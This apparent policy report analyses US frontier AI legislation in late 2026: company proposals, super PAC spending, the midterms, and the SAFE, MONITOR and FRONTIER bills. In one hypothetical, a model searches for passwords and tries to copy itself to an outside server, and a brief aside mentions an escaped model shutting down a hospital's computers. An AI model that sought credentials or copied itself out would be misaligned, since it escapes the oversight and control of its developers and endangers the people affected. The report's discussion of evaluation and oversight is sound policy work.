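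Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by writing the limits itself, because companies that obey the same law are not making an agreement with each other.

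### The Altman–Brockman proposal of 30 November

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Lehane had in September. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

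Lehane had already written that governments should set shared bars for slowing or stopping development. The November proposal added a possible yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

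If a model gives the first word of a two-word passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity on that passage is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

A developer can calculate perplexity with little compute and without having a model attempt anything dangerous. Perplexity also tracks the results of training more directly than the FRONTIER Act's count of operations does.

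Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered in his paper of 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit and still build a model that regulators would want to stop.

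The proposal for a pact between laboratories did not call for any action by Congress. The pact would bind only the laboratories that joined, and it would directly raise the antitrust question. When members of Congress were deciding what to do in December, the September request was still the only one from OpenAI that they could meet by passing a law.

### Where Amodei asked for more

Amodei published his own plan for Congress the same month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also prevent AI systems from developing their successors entirely on their own, and slow progress at the frontier as a whole. OpenAI had already asked for risk assessments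 and outside testing. The table compares the outline with OpenAI's June blueprint and September post.

| Subject | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Outside testing | Federal evaluation before release, plus periodic assessments and audits | Mandatory testing and auditing |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Not in the request to Congress | Mandatory |
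| Power to stop a model | The developer decides on release | The government could block risky training |
| Recursive self-improvement | Shared measures of progress, and safety bars with no stated enforcer | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Because they work inside the company, they can notice that staff have skipped a test, which an auditor who visits once a year and sees what the company has prepared might miss. Anthropic had already let such evaluators in voluntarily, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in mid-November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The two companies' practices therefore differed less than the legal requirements they wanted.

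The waiting period is the larger departure. A company that finished a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop a successor. Staff and outside evaluators would have that time to look for problems before the model began writing code or designing experiments for the next one. OpenAI's blueprint ties federal testing to public release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone had to test it.

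To apply the wait, a regulator would need a measure of capability to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last. Kaplan and Pachocki were arguing about this problem. Similarly, to use the power to block training, officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, using evidence from smaller ones.

Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that careful companies can build it safely. He later said on X that he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but he thought this was unlikely.

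Outside Anthropic, the November proposals met a "chilly reception", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term usually describes an agency that has come to serve the companies it regulates, but critics of the laboratories also use it when large companies help write rules that they can already meet and smaller rivals cannot. Stanciuc had made a similar point about OpenAI the day after its request, writing that a company asking for regulation is "usually asking to be regulated in a particular way".

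Rules that apply equally to everyone can still favor large companies, because compliance costs do not shrink with revenue. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

OpenAI's proposed exemptions would remove this burden from most of the industry. A startup building a product on someone else's model would pay nothing, so the accusation is wrong about such companies.

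It has more force against two other groups. The first is new laboratories just reaching the frontier, which would take on the full set of duties when they had the least revenue to pay for them. Congress can address this with revenue thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only above $5 billion in annual revenue, while Lehane's post contains no such threshold.

Developers of open-weight models are the second group. Lehane wanted to spare them, but he also expected open models to "increasingly approach today's frontier". If the law sets a fixed capability threshold, some open models will cross it. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a monitoring duty that is routine for OpenAI could amount to a ban on publishing weights. If the threshold instead rises with the best models, open developers would mostly stay exempt,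 but so would models as dangerous as those that prompted the law.

OpenAI could already meet much of what it asked for. In the same post, Lehane described the monitoring, isolation and alignment evaluation that the company had introduced for its own models. A law requiring these would add little work for OpenAI. The law might still be useful, because it would stop the company from dropping a safeguard under commercial pressure and would bind competitors that had never adopted it.

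Amodei's plan is harder to explain as self-interest, though not impossible. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favored regulation and agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A rule that limited every company to the same rate of improvement would preserve Anthropic's lead. A rule that made a company wait only after a large advance would delay the leader first and give others time to catch up. Amodei's outline could lead to either rule, depending on how Congress drafted it.

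The same objection applies to Sacks's own position, because he had praised the September accord, under which six very large companies develop their own standards. Under a statute, smaller companies could at least argue their case in hearings, and a court could review how the agency applied the law.

The companies answered the charge in different ways. Lehane wrote that a good framework "should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power", because public standards would replace what he called private governance, in which laboratories set their own rules. He added that the rules should avoid "entrenching incumbents". In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always argued for well-considered regulation, even when that brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture. In the November essay he said the company had often given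 up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

None of this refutes the charge, since a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported a response to Amodei from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was leaving the House. Massie wrote that technology executives both draft the laws that regulate them and set up political committees to fund politicians. He didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

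### OpenAI's money and its executives' money

AI money entered the election mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. The two large networks each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards, had substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that it not spend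 the money on elections.

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded committee. It also said that Brockman's donations were personal and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published on 29 September, names OpenAI first among the companies and individuals that had together given more than $180 million to industry super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. This account and OpenAI's denial could both be accurate, because the denial mentions super PACs and candidates but not nonprofit groups, and covers only the period up to June. The $180 million total combines company and personal money, so it does not establish that OpenAI funded election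 spending.

Brockman's gift was still awkward for the company. Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. About ten days after OpenAI's June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to a *New York Times* report of 30 September recounted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Employees had criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to staff pressure.

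When OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, $25 million from its president, Brockman, was still funding a group that campaigned for light ones. The public did not yet know that he had stopped giving. Legislators had reason to consider both the request and the donation when judging how serious OpenAI was. OpenAI's position on state law was close to the group's, though, because OpenAI had also called for federal preemption in its June blueprint.

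### What the super PACs bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Much of it went to the Democratic primary in Manhattan's 12th District, where Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. More than $40 million of outside money from all sources made the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

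Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the candidate who beat him did not oppose regulation either.

After that the networks grew cautious. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, but when Sledge analyzed the records in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI systems that might take their jobs. The table shows the Bores primary and some of the closest November races.

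| Race | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with the group Building the Future | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
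| Florida 25th, House | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1st, House | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |

Most Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats where its candidates would have won anyway, and had just over $20 million left, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A win rate that included safe seats would make the spending look more effective than it was.

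Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its candidates lost both races in the table where it opposed Leading the Future, even though it outspent that network in each. Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The remaining $20 million still matters to Congress because members voting on AI in December or in 2027 know that Leading the Future can start the next campaign with it. But after South Carolina, a candidate might reasonably fear the group's help as much as its opposition.

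### The result and whether AI decided it

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and take over in January.

Polls taken around the election show broad support for some kind of AI regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited, 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek gave neither the sample size nor the exact question, so it is hard to know what respondents understood by "guardrails". The word could equally describe the voluntary accord or the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted. The 91% figure is evidence that doing nothing was unpopular, but it is little evidence of which bill voters preferred.

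*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites two other polls. In September CNN found that more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building data centers in their area.

The clearest voting evidence also concerns AI data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Unlike a vote for a candidate, a ballot measure covers a single subject. But people who vote against a data center may be thinking of their electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no opinion on testing frontier models.

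The strongest evidence that industry spending affected a seat in Congress comes from South Carolina. Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers", and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the nickname. An outside group told voters in an advertisement that data centers were funding Graham so that they would not be regulated. Andrews could cite the industry's spending as evidence for her attack, and she won in a normally safe Republican state.

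She also campaigned on the cost of living, health care and ending a war, and Republicans lost close races in many places that year, including some where AI money gave neither side an advantage. Graham had been in the Senate only since July. Nobody can tell how much of the 4.4-point margin came from AI without comparing voters who saw the data-center attacks with similar voters who didn't.

Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, judged that it was rarely the headline issue. Both can be true if AI came up often but seldom first. But politicians respond to what they believe moved voters, and after November many had reason to think that looking too close to the AI industry was politically dangerous.

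### Why the parties might settle or wait

The election gave Democrats a reason to hold out until January, when they would control the committees and decide which bills reached the floor. They could then start from a bill that left state laws alone, whereas in the lame-duck session they would have to bargain with Ted Cruz over a bill on his terms and probably accept some preemption of those laws.

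Their majority would not be enough to make that bill law, because it would almost certainly still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump would remain president until January 2029. Democrats therefore had to weigh a weaker bill now against a stronger one that might never pass. If the December compromise was worth 40% as much as the ideal bill, accepting it made sense unless the ideal bill had a better than 40% chance of becoming law later. Because models would keep improving, delay made the compromise more attractive. Permanent preemption, like that in the FRONTIER Act, made it less attractive because states could not make up for a weak federal law with their own.

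December was the Republicans' last chance to write the text while they controlled both chambers. Those who most wanted to override state AI laws had the strongest reason to compromise, because states could keep passing such laws until Congress stopped them, and a Democratic Congress was less likely to stop them. Members who had just seen colleagues lose races over data centers might also have wanted a vote for AI safety on their record.

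But Republicans who mainly wanted to avoid federal regulation could wait, because they expected to keep enough Senate votes to block a bill, and Trump could veto one. After he spoke against "robust regulation" in November, Republican senators had little reason to spend the last weeks of their majority on a bill he might refuse to sign.

This left few possible deals. Republicans were mainly offering a vote before January, which Democrats needed less than they had in September. In return, they still mainly wanted preemption, which Democrats now had better reason to refuse. A small bill without preemption seemed more plausible, but it would give nothing to the Republicans who cared most about state laws.

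OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer December. It had told Congress that time to act was running out, and if it still wanted federal law to override state laws, as it had in June, the outgoing Congress was more likely to agree than the next one. Amodei expected the fight to last longer. He wrote that the next few months would be "an intense time for AI legislation" and that he would press for strong rules in the states as well as in Washington.

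## The three frontier safety bills published after the election

In the month after the election, members of Congress published three frontier safety bills. All three would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, and none would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and released a full draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. None had become law by 5 December.

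In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called the SAFE and MONITOR bills the strongest and most comprehensive AI legislation so far. That ranking leaves out September's Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause advanced development altogether.

### How far each proposal had got

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) was still a discussion draft. When Jacobs (D-California), Beyer (D-Virginia) and Maloy (R-Utah) published the outline, Beyer said they were still asking experts for comments and working with the committees that would handle the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer's release of 2 December, carried by Targeted News Service, also describes the full text as a discussion draft.

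The office of Schiff, a California Democrat, announced on 3 December that he was introducing an AI safety package that day. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, a newsletter published four days after OpenAI's request, Schiff (2026) had called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He thought Congress would have to require them of every company.

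The status of Trahan's revision is less clear. Hashim and colleagues count it among three serious bills "on the table" but give no bill number. The July version, H.R. 9925, was still pending. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* lists Jay Obernolte as its sponsor. Trahan could not rewrite his bill alone, but she could introduce hers separately, or a committee could adopt her text as an amendment to his.

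### What the bills would do

Under all three bills, a regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block the dangerous ones. The bills differ on who does the evaluating and what happens if the government does nothing.

| Subject | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) |
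| Form on 5 December | Published text | Discussion draft | Bill announced on 3 December |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with new powers for CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | The model must meet federal standards | The government must approve the model |
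| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders | Yes |
| Stricter state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing bill. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does through voluntary reviews and improvised export controls. Licensing would replace these with a rule, and a company could normally challenge the refusal of a license in court.

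A backlog of reviews would have different effects under licensing and under a power to block. Suppose the regulator can finish ten reviews a year and companies submit fifteen models. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, the other five could go on sale without a federal evaluation. Under a licensing law, they would have to wait, unless Congress included a deadline. The backlog would therefore do more harm under licensing if most models are safe, and more under a power to block if a dangerous model is released without review.

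Hashim and colleagues do not give the three bills' computing thresholds or incident-reporting deadlines. It is unclear whether Trahan's revision kept the July bill's threshold, 72-hour reporting deadline and daily fines. The SAFE sponsors promised incident reporting, safety frameworks and civil penalties, but their announcement of the outline does not give the penalty amounts.

The threshold matters because a federal test or license would not cover models below it. The sponsors published all three proposals before 4 December, when Anthropic's disclosure showed that most of its 2026 models would fall below the July bill's threshold.

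The SAFE draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it never meant the model to go there. A federal rule like this would settle much of a case like the Hugging Face class action before it reached a judge. The rule's strictness would depend on whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution still had to pay.

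### Private verifiers or government evaluators

People who otherwise want similar laws disagree about who should do the evaluations. Both sides start from the fact that nobody yet has reliable tests for the most serious risks.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article on the June draft, uses this to argue for licensing private organizations. Today the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which get whatever access they can negotiate. If the largest developers had to hire a licensed organization, money and talent would go into measurement, and the tests would improve faster than in a single government office.

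Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's advocacy group, draws the opposite conclusion. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that a private market for this work does not exist and will take time to develop, so the government must do the checking at first. ARI says the government could gradually hand the work over to approved private organizations if a healthy market developed, but should always keep the authority to act itself.

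Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, preferred the FRONTIER approach for another reason. The July bill did not write detailed technical standards into law. Verification organizations would judge whether each company's own framework was adequate, and they could change their judgment as models and best practices changed. His argument is stronger against standards fixed by Congress than against the SAFE draft, which would have the government set standards. An agency can revise its standards without a new statute, though usually more slowly than a private assessor can revise a test.

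Only a handful of companies are large enough to need a private verifier under the July bill's top tier, so a verifier that lost a client over a harsh report might lose a quarter of its income. To monitor this risk, the bill would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of the companies it audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong.

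Government evaluators are not paid by the developer, but they depend on Congress for their budget and take instructions from the president's appointees. CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for few people able to test a frontier model, and not enough to station inside several companies. An administration that disliked the law could also leave the posts empty. But a private verifier paid by the developer has an incentive to overlook dangers, and poor tests would make it more likely to miss them. ARI's sequence therefore seems more sensible for the first few years, provided that Congress funds it.

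### One dangerous model under each bill

The following hypothetical case considers each of the three bills separately, as if it alone were fully in force. A laboratory finishes a much more capable model on 2 January. It immediately starts using the model to write code and design experiments for the next one, and plans to sell access on 1 April. On 1 March, an evaluator discovers that the model, when given a long research task, looks for passwords and tries to copy itself to a server outside the company.

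**Under the SAFE AI Act**, government evaluators inside the company would test the model before the laboratory used it internally. They might therefore find the problem in January, before the model had done any research. If they missed it then and found it on 1 March, the government would know the same day, because the evaluators work for it. The model would have to meet federal standards before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block it as unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could act faster under an emergency authority, which Jacobs described as a power for "a serious and immediate danger". A model that is actively trying to copy itself would probably qualify.

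**Under the MONITOR Act**, the evaluator would come from an independent verification organization. The laboratory could not sell the model on 1 April without federal approval, and an official who had read the finding would presumably refuse to give it. The laboratory would then have to fix the model or give up the release. But approval is required only for release, so the laboratory could already have used the model for research for two months. To stop that work, the government would have to use a separate power to block dangerous models.

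**Under the revised FRONTIER Act**, the evaluator would again come from a verification organization, but the company could release the model unless the government intervened. If the revision keeps the July timetable and the organization sends its report to the company and the government on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to answer, and the organization would have until 22 March to judge the answer. The Commerce Department would then have ten days before the planned release to decide whether to act. It could act sooner, but under the July text it would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and support its order with adequate evidence in a hearing.

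That timetable also makes the timing of the discovery less certain. The July bill required an assessment at least every six months. If the last one came out in December, the next might not be due until June, well after the release. A developer would have to send the government a summary of internal use roughly every three months, but it would write that summary itself.

The July bill would have checked the government's power by letting developers challenge orders in court and by sending Congress a copy of each order and a report twice a year on how the department had used the power, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The SAFE sponsors also promised due process. Due process matters in the example because the evaluator could be wrong. A model that looks for passwords inside a test built to tempt it may behave differently elsewhere, and a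 company that has spent billions on training will want a chance to show that it does.

### What a stricter state law would add

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. If federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident and a state gives it 24, the developer must meet the 24-hour deadline in that state. If the state allows 15 days, the developer must still report within the federal 72 hours.

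California legislators introduced a group of AI bills on 7 December. The bills would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent auditors in the companies that build the most advanced models.

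The bill most relevant to the example is SB 27, from state senator Josh Becker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a reading of the California texts, lists its main provisions:

- limits on the share of computing power that a company can use for AI research;
- minimum spending on safety and security;
- a delay before a company can use a new model for AI research;
- possible limits on how fast capabilities advance, and on how far.

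Under such a law, the laboratory in the example could not have started using its model on 2 January, and the evaluator would have had more time to find the password problem. The law would add most to the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, which focus on release. The SAFE AI Act would already require a federal test before internal use, so the state would mainly be guarding against a poor or rushed test.

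California officials could also enforce California law, even if the Commerce Secretary read the report and did nothing.

But California can most easily regulate research within its borders, and a company might move that research to another state. A federal floor also does not protect every state rule. Courts can set aside a state law that makes it impossible to obey a federal law or that frustrates the federal law's purpose, even when Congress has included language protecting state law. The Supreme Court held this in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* in 2000, a case about airbags. If California ordered a company to publish test results that federal evaluators had classified, the company could not obey both governments, and California would lose. California could more easily defend a waiting period longer than the federal one, because a company that waits longer obeys both laws.

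Mowshowitz endorsed SB 27 with reservations. He expected "some very good objections" to its key provisions, and wrote that a year earlier he would have worried too much about poor or overly aggressive implementation to support it. He changed his mind because he thought AI systems might be improving themselves within a year. He was more comfortable with AB 1, a milder bill that would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law.

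### Limits on growth and on automated research

Unlike the other two bills, the SAFE draft would let CAISI require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with recursive self-improvement.

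Limiting growth in a model's capabilities requires a way to measure them. CAISI and a company could choose a fixed set of research tasks, and the company could agree that each new model will complete at most ten percentage points more of them than the last one. If the old model completes 40%, a successor at 48% is within the limit and one at 65% is not. The company would have to stop training early or leave the stronger model unused until CAISI was satisfied. This limit targets what people are worried about, but a company could keep the score down by neglecting the chosen tasks while the model improved at others. Jared Kaplan had made the same objection to using perplexity as the measure.

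Limits on inputs are easier to check. CAISI could let a company with 100,000 AI chips use 20,000 of them for research, and an evaluator inside the company could confirm this from the computer logs. But these limits weaken as algorithms improve. If researchers learn to get twice as much from each chip, 20,000 chips do the work of 40,000, and CAISI would have to halve the limit to keep its effect.

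The wording doesn't settle who chooses the number, though companies specify it in the passage that Hashim and colleagues quote. A company could propose a generous limit and keep to it without slowing down. The power would be much more useful if CAISI could reject the proposal or set its own figure.

Human oversight also comes in degrees. If AI agents made 5,000 changes to a company's research code in a day and a researcher approved the whole batch in an hour, a human would have signed off on everything but spent less than a second on each change. A rule against fully automated research would therefore have to specify what people must understand or decide, such as the purpose of each large experiment and the results that justify the next one. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the clause would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, though it would not require a ban.

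On this subject, OpenAI had asked Congress only for shared measures of progress. Dario Amodei's outline is closer to the SAFE draft, but its fixed waiting period leaves the regulator less to decide. A fixed wait is simpler to enforce, while CAISI could fit its limits to each model. Because measurement in this field is so poor, the fixed wait may be the safer starting point.

### The 18-month delay

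Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but the tests, standards and limits on growth would come later. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem.

If the president had signed the draft on 18 December 2026, most of its provisions would have taken effect on 18 June 2028. If it were signed in the summer of 2027, the main powers would not take effect until around January 2029, when the next president takes office. Mowshowitz expects self-improving AI much sooner than either date. If he is right, companies will have automated AI research before the powers in the only federal bill that covers it take effect.

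There are good reasons for some delay. An agency has to write rules, take comments on them, and hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. Khan pointed out in reviewing OpenAI's blueprint that severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. A regulator that had to apply standards in six months might adopt weak ones and find them hard to change.

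Those reasons don't apply equally to everything in the bill. Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, somewhere to send reports and staff who can read them. The July FRONTIER Act would have opened its reporting channel within about six months. In the SAFE AI Act, Congress could also have companies start reporting incidents early, then let evaluators into companies, and leave binding standards until last. The early reports would also give the regulator evidence for writing those standards.

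Emergency authority fills only part of the gap, because the Secretary has to know about a dangerous model to halt it. For the first 18 months, the government would have no evaluators inside the companies under the act. It would depend on voluntary testing, the auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord, whistleblowers, and information from states. In the example above, the Secretary could have stopped the model on 1 March, but perhaps nobody would have told the department what the evaluator had seen.

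The wait is easier to accept because the SAFE AI Act, unlike the July FRONTIER Act, would leave state laws alone. Developers would still have to send incident reports to California, New York and Illinois while the federal system was being built. Beyer had said that Congress should act swiftly and also "get it right", and the sponsors could still change the dates because the text was a draft.

### Objections from safety groups, companies and Republicans

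Safety groups had set out their minimum terms two months before the new bills. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and at least 17 other organizations asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, evaluation before internal and external use, and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group.

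The SAFE AI Act fits that letter best because it includes federal standards and tests before internal use. The revised FRONTIER Act protects state law but lacks the binding federal standards that the letter treats as essential. Trahan had presented her earlier bill as only a start. Someone who accepts that argument could support a modest federal law now, as long as states can strengthen it. The argument was much weaker in July, when the bill would have stopped states from doing so.

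AI companies had more to object to, because all three new bills would let the government overrule a developer's decision to release a model. Anthropic's position had shifted. A discussion draft that it circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it already was. A month later, Amodei was asking for government power to block risky training, so lawmakers could reasonably wonder which position Anthropic's lobbyists would defend.

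The trade group NetChoice had objected even to the June draft's auditing rules, which were milder than requiring a license or resident federal inspectors. Jacobs told the industry, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy said companies building the most powerful systems should be able to show that they had "done their homework" before those systems were widely used, and that the bill would give them clear rules.

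The new bills did little to address the objections Ted Cruz raised in September to Mark Warner's bill. They would give the Commerce Department more power and leave differing state laws in place. Cruz might prefer the outside verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills to the government evaluators in SAFE.

The power to block a model was probably not the main obstacle. The draft that Cruz was negotiating in September would also have let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would have overridden state AI laws as well. The parties were closer on federal power over models than their speeches suggested, but they disagreed more about whether to override state laws.

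Some Republicans outside the leadership were looking for their own position. In an article for *Transformer*, the newsletter that Hashim edits, Nathaniel Moran of Texas argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. His position is compatible with a federal safety law, but would be hard to reconcile with a license that could delay every release.

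### Obernolte's absence and the move to a federal floor

Obernolte led the July bill, but his name was not on Trahan's revision. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan said she was still talking to him, but they give no reason for his absence. The most likely reason is that the revision keeps the duties for developers that he had accepted but drops the limits on states that she had accepted in return. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, so signing the revision would have meant giving up limits he had wanted for more than a year.

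Trahan had been under pressure from her own side to change course. In June ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. Carson and Bullock had attacked the June draft's preemption clause. The September letter repeated the demand, and then Democrats won the election, which gave Trahan less need to accept a Republican's terms. The timing fits with any of these having influenced her, but it doesn't show which mattered most.

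The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had always left state laws alone, making its federal rules a floor. Now the House members writing the most detailed frontier rules took the same approach. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift was mainly among Democrats, who no longer treated preemption as a concession they had to make to get a federal law.

Trahan lost her Republican support as a result. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists six sponsors for the July bill, three of them Republicans. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three, and Maloy was its only Republican.

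But the losses don't follow the strictness of the bills. The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers and had no Republican sponsor, while the SAFE AI Act requires the most and had one. If heavy duties were mainly what put Republicans off, we would expect the opposite. With so few sponsors this is weak evidence, and Maloy's own interest in the subject may explain her choice as well as anything in the text does.

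Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", a reason that many Republicans share in other areas of policy. In June Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, had called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). So a federal floor puts off Republicans who want one national rule for the industry, but it may attract those who want states to keep their power. On 5 December the Republicans who wanted one national rule still included the president and Cruz, whose committee would handle a Senate bill.

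## The last weeks of the session: the defense bill, hearings and plans for January

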